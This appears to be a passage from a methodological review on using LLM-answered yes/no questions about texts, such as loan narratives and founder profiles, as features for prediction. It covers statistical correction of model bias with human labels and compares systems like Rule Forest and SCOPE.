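If the false-yes rate had been 10% in both groups, both observed rates would have been 26%. Errors unrelated to the outcome tend to shrink real differences rather than create false ones. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) illustrates this with simulated annotators and a true effect of 1.0. An annotator with random errors led to an estimate of about 0.62, and two annotators who were more accurate overall but made systematic errors distorted the effect more.

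Wrong conclusions are common with real data too. *Large Language Model Hacking* tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. The best models in the study, from 2025 or earlier, led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. Most of these errors were missed effects, but some were false positives.

### Correcting the estimates with human answers

If the researcher knows the model's error rates in each group, rearranging the formula recovers the truth:

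`true rate = (observed rate − false-yes rate) / (sensitivity − false-yes rate)`

This gives a corrected rate of (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.20 for expired loans and (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.20 for funded loans. The correction requires error rates measured separately for each group. Using the average false-yes rate of 10% for both groups would give "corrected" rates of 15% and 25%, increasing the false difference from 8 points to 10.

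Fiedler found the same problem when comparing two models' accuracy on biology questions. One model was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but it came out 12.7 points behind when scored by an LLM judge's raw verdicts. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids estimating the two error rates. People answer the question for a random sample, and the researcher subtracts the model's average overcount from its observed rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as:

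`corrected rate = model's YES rate − average of (model's answer − human answer)`

Suppose people answer the question for 200 loans in each group. In the funded sample, they would typically find 24 wrong YES answers and 4 wrong NOs, a net overcount of 20 in 200, which lowers the classifier's YES rate from 30% to 20%. In the expired sample, they would typically find 8 wrong YES answers and 4 wrong NOs, which lowers the rate from 22% to 20%. The corrected difference between the groups has a standard error of about 2.8 points, compared with 3.6 points using the 400 human answers alone.

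The improvement depends on how well the model's answers correlate with the human ones. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), applying the full correction with a weakly correlated judge produced estimates up to 1.8 times as variable as those from the human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, estimates how much weight to give the model's answers. It prevented most of the harm in that study, but the gains over using human labels alone were small at best.

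*Design-based supervised learning* (DSL) adds a step. A small statistical model first learns to predict the human answer from the LLM's answer and the other variables in the analysis, such as the loan's outcome. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use this formula to calculate a corrected answer for each text:

`corrected answer = g + (S / π) × (human answer − g)`

Here g is the predicted answer, S is 1 if a person answered the question for this text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for human review. Suppose g is 1 (YES) for five similar narratives whose correct answer is NO, and π is 0.2. On average, a person reviews one of the five. The corrected answer for that narrative is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.2 = −4, and the other four stay at 1. The five corrected answers add up to 0, which is the correct number of YES answers. The researcher then uses the corrected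 answers in an ordinary regression.

A text's human answer must not be used to predict its g. Wang and Li therefore use cross-fitting, in which they split the texts into five parts and predict g for each part with a model trained on the other four.

They also found that giving DSL the model's probabilities instead of its chosen labels reduced the error of the regression estimates by 0.6% to 4.1% across three datasets and three LLMs. The earlier objection to giving P(YES) to the combiner doesn't apply here, because the human answers still determine what the analysis estimates.

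### What the correction assumes

Both methods need a human-labelled sample chosen at random, with a known chance of selection for every text. If people label only the narratives that look difficult, the model's error rate in that sample won't match its error rate elsewhere. The human labels also have to be right because, as Wang and Li note, the correction can't remove systematic errors in them. If the human coders know which loans were funded, that knowledge can leak into their labels, and the correction will preserve the leak.

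A valid correction can make estimates too uncertain to detect a real effect. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, methods such as DSL reduced false positives to the expected rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

The correction also adjusts only averages and regression estimates, leaving individual answers unchanged. It can show that the model overcounts repaid loans by 10 points among funded borrowers, but not which unreviewed narratives the model misread. The combiner still receives the wrong answers for those narratives, so a designer who finds a leak should fix the prompt first.

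### How many narratives, and which ones?

General advice on sample size varies. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labelled items for the statistics its software reports, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. Neither rule works well when the target is rare. For example, a random 5% of the 5,000 Kiva loan narratives is 250 texts, and only about 11 of them describe loans that expired.

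For leakage tests, the number of narratives in the smaller class matters most. To detect a difference between false-yes rates of 5% and 15%, 200 labelled narratives per class are usually enough, because the difference is then about three times its standard error. With 50 per class, the difference is only 1.5 times its standard error, and the test would often miss it. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many narratives.

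A designer can therefore sample expired loans more heavily, as long as the analysis weights the results to account for it. If people label 200 of the 220 expired loans and 200 of the 4,780 funded ones, each labelled funded loan counts as about 24 loans in an estimate for the whole platform. Estimates within a single class need no weighting, because the sample is still random within each class.

The designer can run the leakage tests as often as necessary on the development loans, the loans not set aside for the final test. The single run on the test loans can then measure leakage as well as predictions. Reserving half of the expired loans for testing would leave about 110 for the final audit. Comparing those with 200 funded loans is usually still enough to detect the 10-point difference in false-yes rates.

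Tuning a prompt on the test loans invalidates both results. The model will make fewer errors on the narratives used to tune the prompt than on new ones, so a correction based on those errors will be too small. Rewriting a question until its gap disappears has a similar effect, since some versions will show no gap by chance. *Large Language Model Hacking* shows that a researcher choosing among 18 models and a handful of prompts per task could produce a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the correct labels showed none.

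Even without any tuning, testing 30 questions at the usual 5% level will produce one or two false alarms on average. A designer can repeat a failed test on fresh development loans before rewriting the question. If the final audit on the test loans reveals a leak, any revised prompt needs a final test on new loans.

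## Do separate questions predict the hidden label as well as asking for it directly?

In most published comparisons, separate questions predict the label about as well as asking the same model directly, or better. The margin depends on how capable the model is, how the combiner works and whether a written rule decides the label. Some comparisons also give the question-based system an advantage, because its combiner learns from labelled cases while the direct prompt includes few or none.

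### Who knows the target?

Griffin and colleagues built Rule Forest, Mazza and Levi built SCOPE, Muric and colleagues built ICE-T, and Benara and colleagues built QA-Emb (question-answering embeddings). *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a fifth system, in which a model extracts facts from a text and a logic program applies an expert's rule to them.

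| System | What the questions reveal about the target | Combiner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule Forest | They don't mention it | Equal-weight vote |
| SCOPE | Each contains one part of the policy | Python code |
| ICE-T | One of the five is the target question | Fitted classifier |
| QA-Emb | They don't mention it | Regression |
| Structured decomposition | They define parts of the rule, and one nearly restates the target | Logical rule |

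In all five, whoever writes the questions knows the target. Only the answering model's knowledge varies.

### Rule Forest: shortlisting founders with a vote

Griffin and colleagues collected 9,192 profiles of founders whose US companies started between 2010 and 2016. A founder counts as successful if the company sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised more than that. The profiles contain only what an investor could have known at the time, and a language model rewrote them as anonymised summaries.

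The researchers used 497 founders only for writing questions and another 491 only for discarding weak ones. Both groups contained extra successes so that the question writer had enough examples of them. The remaining 8,204 founders included 158 successes, or 1.9%, which matches the real rate.

The questions are single sentences, such as "Does the founder have experience in venture capital?", with no explanation of their scope and no examples. For "Does the founder hold a PhD from a prestigious institution?", the model has to judge for itself which institutions are prestigious. It must also answer YES or NO even when the profile doesn't contain the answer, and nobody checked the answers against the profiles. The paper includes the prompt for writing the questions, but the prompt for answering them is only in the released code.

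The combiner is built in three steps:

1. If two questions get the same answer for more than 85% of founders, keep the one with higher precision.
2. Rank the remaining questions by F0.5, the measure that favours precision.
3. Keep the top N questions and flag a founder who gets at least T YES answers.

The researchers chose N and T using nested cross-validation. They split the 8,204 founders into ten parts, made every choice using nine of them, and measured the result on the tenth. Within the nine, they split the data again to compare different values of N and T. They did this with each part held out in turn, and repeated the procedure with ten random splits. The typical result was eight questions (N) and a threshold of six (T). One successful founder got seven YES answers, including for a strong media presence and a previous executive role, and one NO, for a mainly technical background.

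| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule Forest, equal votes | 0.103 | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| Same pool of questions, fitted weights | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| o3 asked directly, four labelled examples | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.088 |
| GPT-4o mini asked directly, no examples | 0.079 | 0.139 | 0.087 |
| Text embeddings with a fitted classifier | 0.121 | 0.014 | 0.047 |

Rule Forest shortlisted about 120 founders, of whom roughly 13 succeeded, or about one in ten, compared with one in fifty for founders picked at random. When asked directly, o3 flagged 402 founders, of whom about 31 succeeded. It found more of the successes than Rule Forest but also flagged more founders who failed. The 0.010 difference in F0.5 between Rule Forest and o3 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.055, so neither was clearly better.

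The result also depends heavily on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4o mini's questions produced the 0.097 in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5's produced 0.079 and GPT-5.2's only 0.048, both lower than the score from asking GPT-4o mini for the label directly. GPT-5.2 is the stronger model, but it wrote far fewer distinct questions. The 0.097 is the highest of three scores measured on the same founders, so it may be somewhat too high.

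Expert questions helped more. Replacing eight of the model's questions with eight from an investor, such as "Has the founder sold a prior startup for over $50M?", raised precision to 0.164, although the confidence interval for the gain just included zero. With shortlists of about 60 founders, this version had a precision of 0.150, compared with 0.077 for o3. The difference was statistically significant, but o3 had not ranked the founders it flagged. A direct prompt that asked for a probability could have put its best candidates first.

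Answering every question for every founder cost about $21 and would take 67 hours one call at a time, compared with one to two hours for direct prompting. The calls can run in parallel.

### Equal votes or fitted weights?

A regression can give a strong question more weight than a weak one, but it needs enough positive cases to estimate the weights. Griffin and colleagues tested this by reducing the number of successful founders in the sample while keeping the success rate at 1.9%. As the number of successes fell from 158 to the smallest number tested, the regression's F0.5 dropped from 0.092 to 0.043, while the vote's stayed between 0.088 and 0.096.

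With only 15 successes, the regression also gave weight to different questions depending on which part of the data it was fitted to. Two such fits shared 13% of the questions that received any weight, while two versions of the vote shared 51%. Weights that change this much may not reliably show a designer which answers matter.

For the Kiva loans, the regression did slightly better than the vote at the actual expiry rate of 4.4%. When the researchers removed some expired loans to make expiry rarer, the vote did better at every lower rate they tested. The gaps were small, and the researchers call this a qualitative replication. The experiment compared only the regression and the vote, so it doesn't show whether separate questions predict expired loans better than a direct prompt.

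The vote can't give less weight to a question that turns out to be weak. With 220 expired loans in the sample, a designer can reasonably try both combiners on the development loans and keep the vote if the difference is negligible.

### SCOPE: turning a policy into questions and code

When a written policy defines the label, code can apply the policy's conditions exactly. In Mazza and Levi's system, several agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 write the questions and the code.

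The search starts with a single question that contains the whole policy. A weaker model answers it, without reasoning, for a small set of human-labelled cases. One agent traces each wrong verdict to a question or to the code, and another revises the program. Two adversary agents then invent cases where the program's verdict is likely to conflict with the policy, one targeting individual questions and the other targeting how the code combines them.

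An invented case enters the training set only if another agent, which reads the full policy but not the intended label, also assigns that label. Both labels come from the same model, so they could be wrong in the same way. After at most eight rounds, the search returns the program that does best on the original human-labelled cases.

One task concerns customer service. Under its policy, an agent should connect a customer to a person after the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. The target is whether the agent handled this correctly. The program asks two questions, and the code returns "correct" if the answers match:

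| Same request at least three times? | Connected to a person? | Handled correctly? | Test dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YES | YES | Yes | 74 |
| NO | NO | Yes | 73 |
| YES | NO | No | 69 |
| NO | YES | No | 70 |

Neither answer predicts the target on its own, because the agent was right in about half of the dialogues whether the answer was yes or no. Neither a vote over the two answers nor an ordinary regression can express the rule "the answers match", but one line of code can.

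The code also sends only the agent's final reply with the second question, so the model can't judge that reply by whether the customer deserved to reach a person. If some of a loan classifier's questions concerned only one part of a narrative, its code could send only that part with those questions.

A self-contained question can still misstate the policy. In one invented case, a customer reports a missing blender and then learns that someone has signed for it. The policy doesn't count that turn as a repetition, because the new information changes the situation. An early version of the question excluded a turn only if new information changed what the customer "fundamentally needs", so the model counted this one and the verdict was wrong.

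### How much did SCOPE improve accuracy?

Mazza and Levi compared SCOPE with direct prompts and with prompts rewritten by an optimisation algorithm. The optimised prompts are the fairer comparison because the algorithm used the same human-labelled cases that SCOPE learns from. The four tasks were auditing a critic of fitness messages, judging the customer-service dialogues, checking an AI agent's research plan, and identifying which dashboard tiles a user meant. The scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and, for the tile task, the average overlap between the predicted and correct sets of tiles.

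| Answering model and task | Direct prompt | Best optimised prompt | SCOPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano, fitness critic | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, customer service | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, research plan | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, dashboard tiles | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, fitness critic | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, customer service | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
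| Gemini 3.5 Flash, research plan | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, dashboard tiles | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With the weaker model, SCOPE beat the best optimised prompt by 20 points on average. With the stronger model, the gain was about 3 points, and there was no gain on two of the four tasks. Narrow questions seem to help most when the model can't apply the whole policy at once.

For the fitness task with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the search ended with a single question for the entire task, which gave the answering model the whole policy. A designer who needs the target to stay hidden would have to forbid that outcome, even if it scored best.

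The type of combiner mattered too. On the customer-service task with GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE scored 0.82, while two rival methods, one that counted YES answers and one that fitted a logistic regression, both scored 0.58. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the regression method reached 0.92, perhaps because a stronger model can reliably answer one question that combines both conditions. AFlow, a method that searches for sequences of model calls, beat SCOPE in two of the 12 combinations of task and model. Unlike SCOPE, it could let the model reason in intermediate steps.

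### SCOPE's stability, cost and ablation

The programs written for GPT-5.4 nano also worked with other models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running them without reasoning, averaged 0.860 over the four tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the full task and could reason, averaged 0.885 and 0.865.

Mazza and Levi ran the tile task five times with each system. DeepSeek and a large Qwen model, which ran SCOPE's program, changed their prediction at least once on 5% to 7% of cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the full task, did so on 37% and 26%. Part of this difference may come from reasoning, which was switched on only for GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

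Running the programs on an inexpensive model cost 9 to 47 times less than giving the full tasks to Gemini 3.1 Pro. That estimate excludes the cost of the search, which a designer pays once per policy.

In the study's ablation, the researchers removed only the adversaries. Accuracy with GPT-5.4 nano fell by about 4 to 6 points on three tasks and didn't change on customer service. The adversaries therefore explain only a small part of SCOPE's lead over the optimised prompts. The researchers didn't test a version that kept the same questions but also showed the answering model the policy, so the effect of hiding the policy is unknown.

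### Two systems from 2024

ICE-T and QA-Emb came earlier and used models that are now old. Muric and colleagues tested ICE-T on 17 yes/no tasks, 12 of them about patients' eligibility for clinical trials. Compared with asking the main question alone, ICE-T raised the average micro-F1 score, which equals accuracy on tasks like these, from 0.683 to 0.845 with GPT-3.5 and from 0.700 to 0.892 with GPT-4.

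Much of the gain probably came from the labelled training cases. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, a classifier that received just one randomly chosen answer scored about 0.76 on average, well above the 0.683 for direct questions. With four answers, the score rose to 0.80.

Plain accuracy may also exaggerate the gain. On two of the clinical criteria, alcohol abuse and the ability to make medical decisions, ICE-T scored 0.965 with both models, or 83 correct out of 86. The classifier could have reached that score by giving every patient the more common label. The researchers also chose the best of several classifiers by their scores on the test set, which makes the results look better than they would on new cases. On the five tasks outside the clinical data, GPT-4's average gain was about 2 points.

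QA-Emb predicted activity in different parts of a person's brain, which nobody could sensibly ask a language model to predict directly. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of stories during brain scans. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", and smaller models answered them for short passages. A regression then predicted the scans from the answers.

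Its predictions correlated with the real scans 26% more strongly than those of an established interpretable method. They were 5% better than predictions from BERT, an older language model whose internal values have no plain meaning, and 7% worse than predictions from the best Llama model's internal values. For one listener, just 29 questions predicted the scans better than the interpretable method's 985 features.

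Benara and colleagues also trained a small model to give all 674 answers at once, which reduced the computation needed. Its answers matched the original ones 88.5% of the time, and the predictions based on them were almost as accurate.

### When no rule decides the label

Sadowski and Chudziak argue that a task suits their method only if a rule fully determines the label and a model can extract the facts the rule needs. For example, US evidence law defines hearsay as a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true, and each part of that definition can become a question.

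They tested 11 models on whether evidence is hearsay, whether a scientific abstract describes applying a method to a task, and whether a statement follows from a clinical trial's eligibility criteria. Average F1 was 79.8% with their method, 75.2% with a direct prompt containing four or five examples, and 74.1% with step-by-step reasoning. The gain over direct prompting was 7.3 points for the scientific abstracts but only about 3 for the other two tasks. Their method did worse than the direct prompt in 10 of the 33 combinations of model and task, including Claude Haiku 4.5 on hearsay, where it scored 16 points lower.

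The method failed on a medical task that met only one of the conditions: deciding from symptoms and history whether a patient had an upper respiratory tract infection. F1 was 0.145 with the rule and 0.979 with a direct prompt containing examples. The model extracted the facts correctly, but the same symptoms can fit several diagnoses, so no list of required symptoms separates this infection from the others.

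That is strong evidence against using a fixed rule for this kind of task, but not against asking separate questions, because a regression could have learned from labelled patients how much each symptom matters. Loan funding and founder success have no defining rule either, yet Griffin and colleagues' vote predicted founder success better than chance because it learned from past outcomes.

Even fitted weights can't recover information that the yes/no answers leave out. Zhang's claim-by-claim checks scored 7 to 16 points below a single overall judgement on the dataset where they missed incomplete responses. On another dataset, the checks did at least as well as the overall judgement.

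A direct prompt can also predict better by taking a shortcut. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a model that answered a question correctly but couldn't supply the intermediate facts when it had to work through the correct steps. If a direct prompt predicts loan outcomes better than 30 questions do, the questions may leave out relevant evidence, or the direct prompt may be relying on a pattern that won't help on new loans.

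### Should the model combine its own answers?

A designer could return the answers to the model and ask for the label, instead of writing code or fitting a regression. When Sadowski and Chudziak tested this with the same definitions, average F1 fell from 79.8% to 70.1%, which is lower than direct prompting. The drop was about 20 points on clinical-trial eligibility and less than 1 point on hearsay.

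The rules joined only three to five conditions with "and", so the logic was simple. The model apparently introduced new errors when it should only have applied the rule. Asking each question alongside its opposite also lowered F1 by 5.0 points when the logic program combined the answers. Paired questions help measure a bias towards YES or NO, but this result is a reason not to feed both answers directly into a rule.

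*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found similar limits when models judged claims with conflicting evidence. The models often chose a side even though they could answer "conflicting". The researchers had each model first list the evidence for and against the claim, without giving a verdict, and then judge the claim in a fresh prompt that included the list. This corrected 42% to 55% of the mistakes. In one count, it removed 17 wrong verdicts that took a side but added 11 wrong "conflicting" ones, so the model had partly shifted towards answering "conflicting" in general.

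Once the answers are in the table, combining them with software is safer than combining them with a model. It also keeps the target out of every prompt, whereas a model would need the target in its prompt to combine the answers.

### Can leakage be useful?

Espinosa Zarlenga's test on photographs of 200 bird species, using only 22 of the 112 available attributes, supports the argument that leakage can make up for missing concepts. A model that predicted the species from those attributes alone was 47.6% accurate, compared with 73.3% for one that could also pass along 500 unlabelled values from the image.

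Leakage is "benign" in this account if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency, which means that the extra information R covers what the concepts C leave out about the label Y:

`I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)`

Here X is the original input. The other condition, localisation, requires the information about each concept to stay in its own part of the representation. A person can then correct one concept without disturbing the extra information.

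With suitable training, the extra values did not displace the concepts. For each species, the five inputs with the largest weights included on average 4.3 of the five that mattered most to the restricted model, compared with 2.0 without that training. Two restricted models trained from different random starts shared 4.5 of their top five.

A YES or NO answer has no separate place for extra information. Suppose the prompt names the target, and the model changes its answer to a purchase question from NO to YES because the loan looks likely to get funded. The column may predict funding better, but it no longer records whether the narrative names a purchase. Correcting the answer would also remove the useful guess about funding. This leakage fails the localisation condition, so the argument for benign leakage doesn't justify putting the target in the prompt.

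The designer can also ask for a direct forecast of funding in a separate prompt and give it to the combiner as an extra column. The answers to the narrow questions keep their meaning because their prompts include neither the forecast nor the target. Comparing predictions with and without the extra column shows how much the narrow questions miss, and the leakage tests can check that the target hasn't leaked into the other columns.

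As with P(YES), the extra column suits a platform that only ranks loans by risk. It is less suitable if the platform also explains its decisions to borrowers, because much of the prediction may come from the forecast, which doesn't explain why a loan is risky.

### Has anyone tested the effect of hiding the target?

None of these studies isolates the effect of hiding the target. Rule Forest differs from a direct prompt in its questions, its combiner and its use of labelled founders. SCOPE changes all at once the questions, the code and the model's access to the policy. ICE-T shows the target in every version, and QA-Emb has no direct prompt to compare with. In Sadowski and Chudziak's clinical-trial task, one question is whether the statement follows from the criteria, which is almost exactly the target.

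A direct test would use two prompts that are identical except for one added sentence, such as "The answers will be used to predict whether this loan expires unfunded." Researchers would compare the model's answers under each prompt with the answers people gave for the same narratives, and compare the resulting predictions with the outcomes of new loans.

The test would need both comparisons because the added sentence might improve the predictions while making the answers less accurate. This could happen if it made the model answer according to its overall guess. Researchers who measured only the predictions would then conclude that hiding the target was a mistake.
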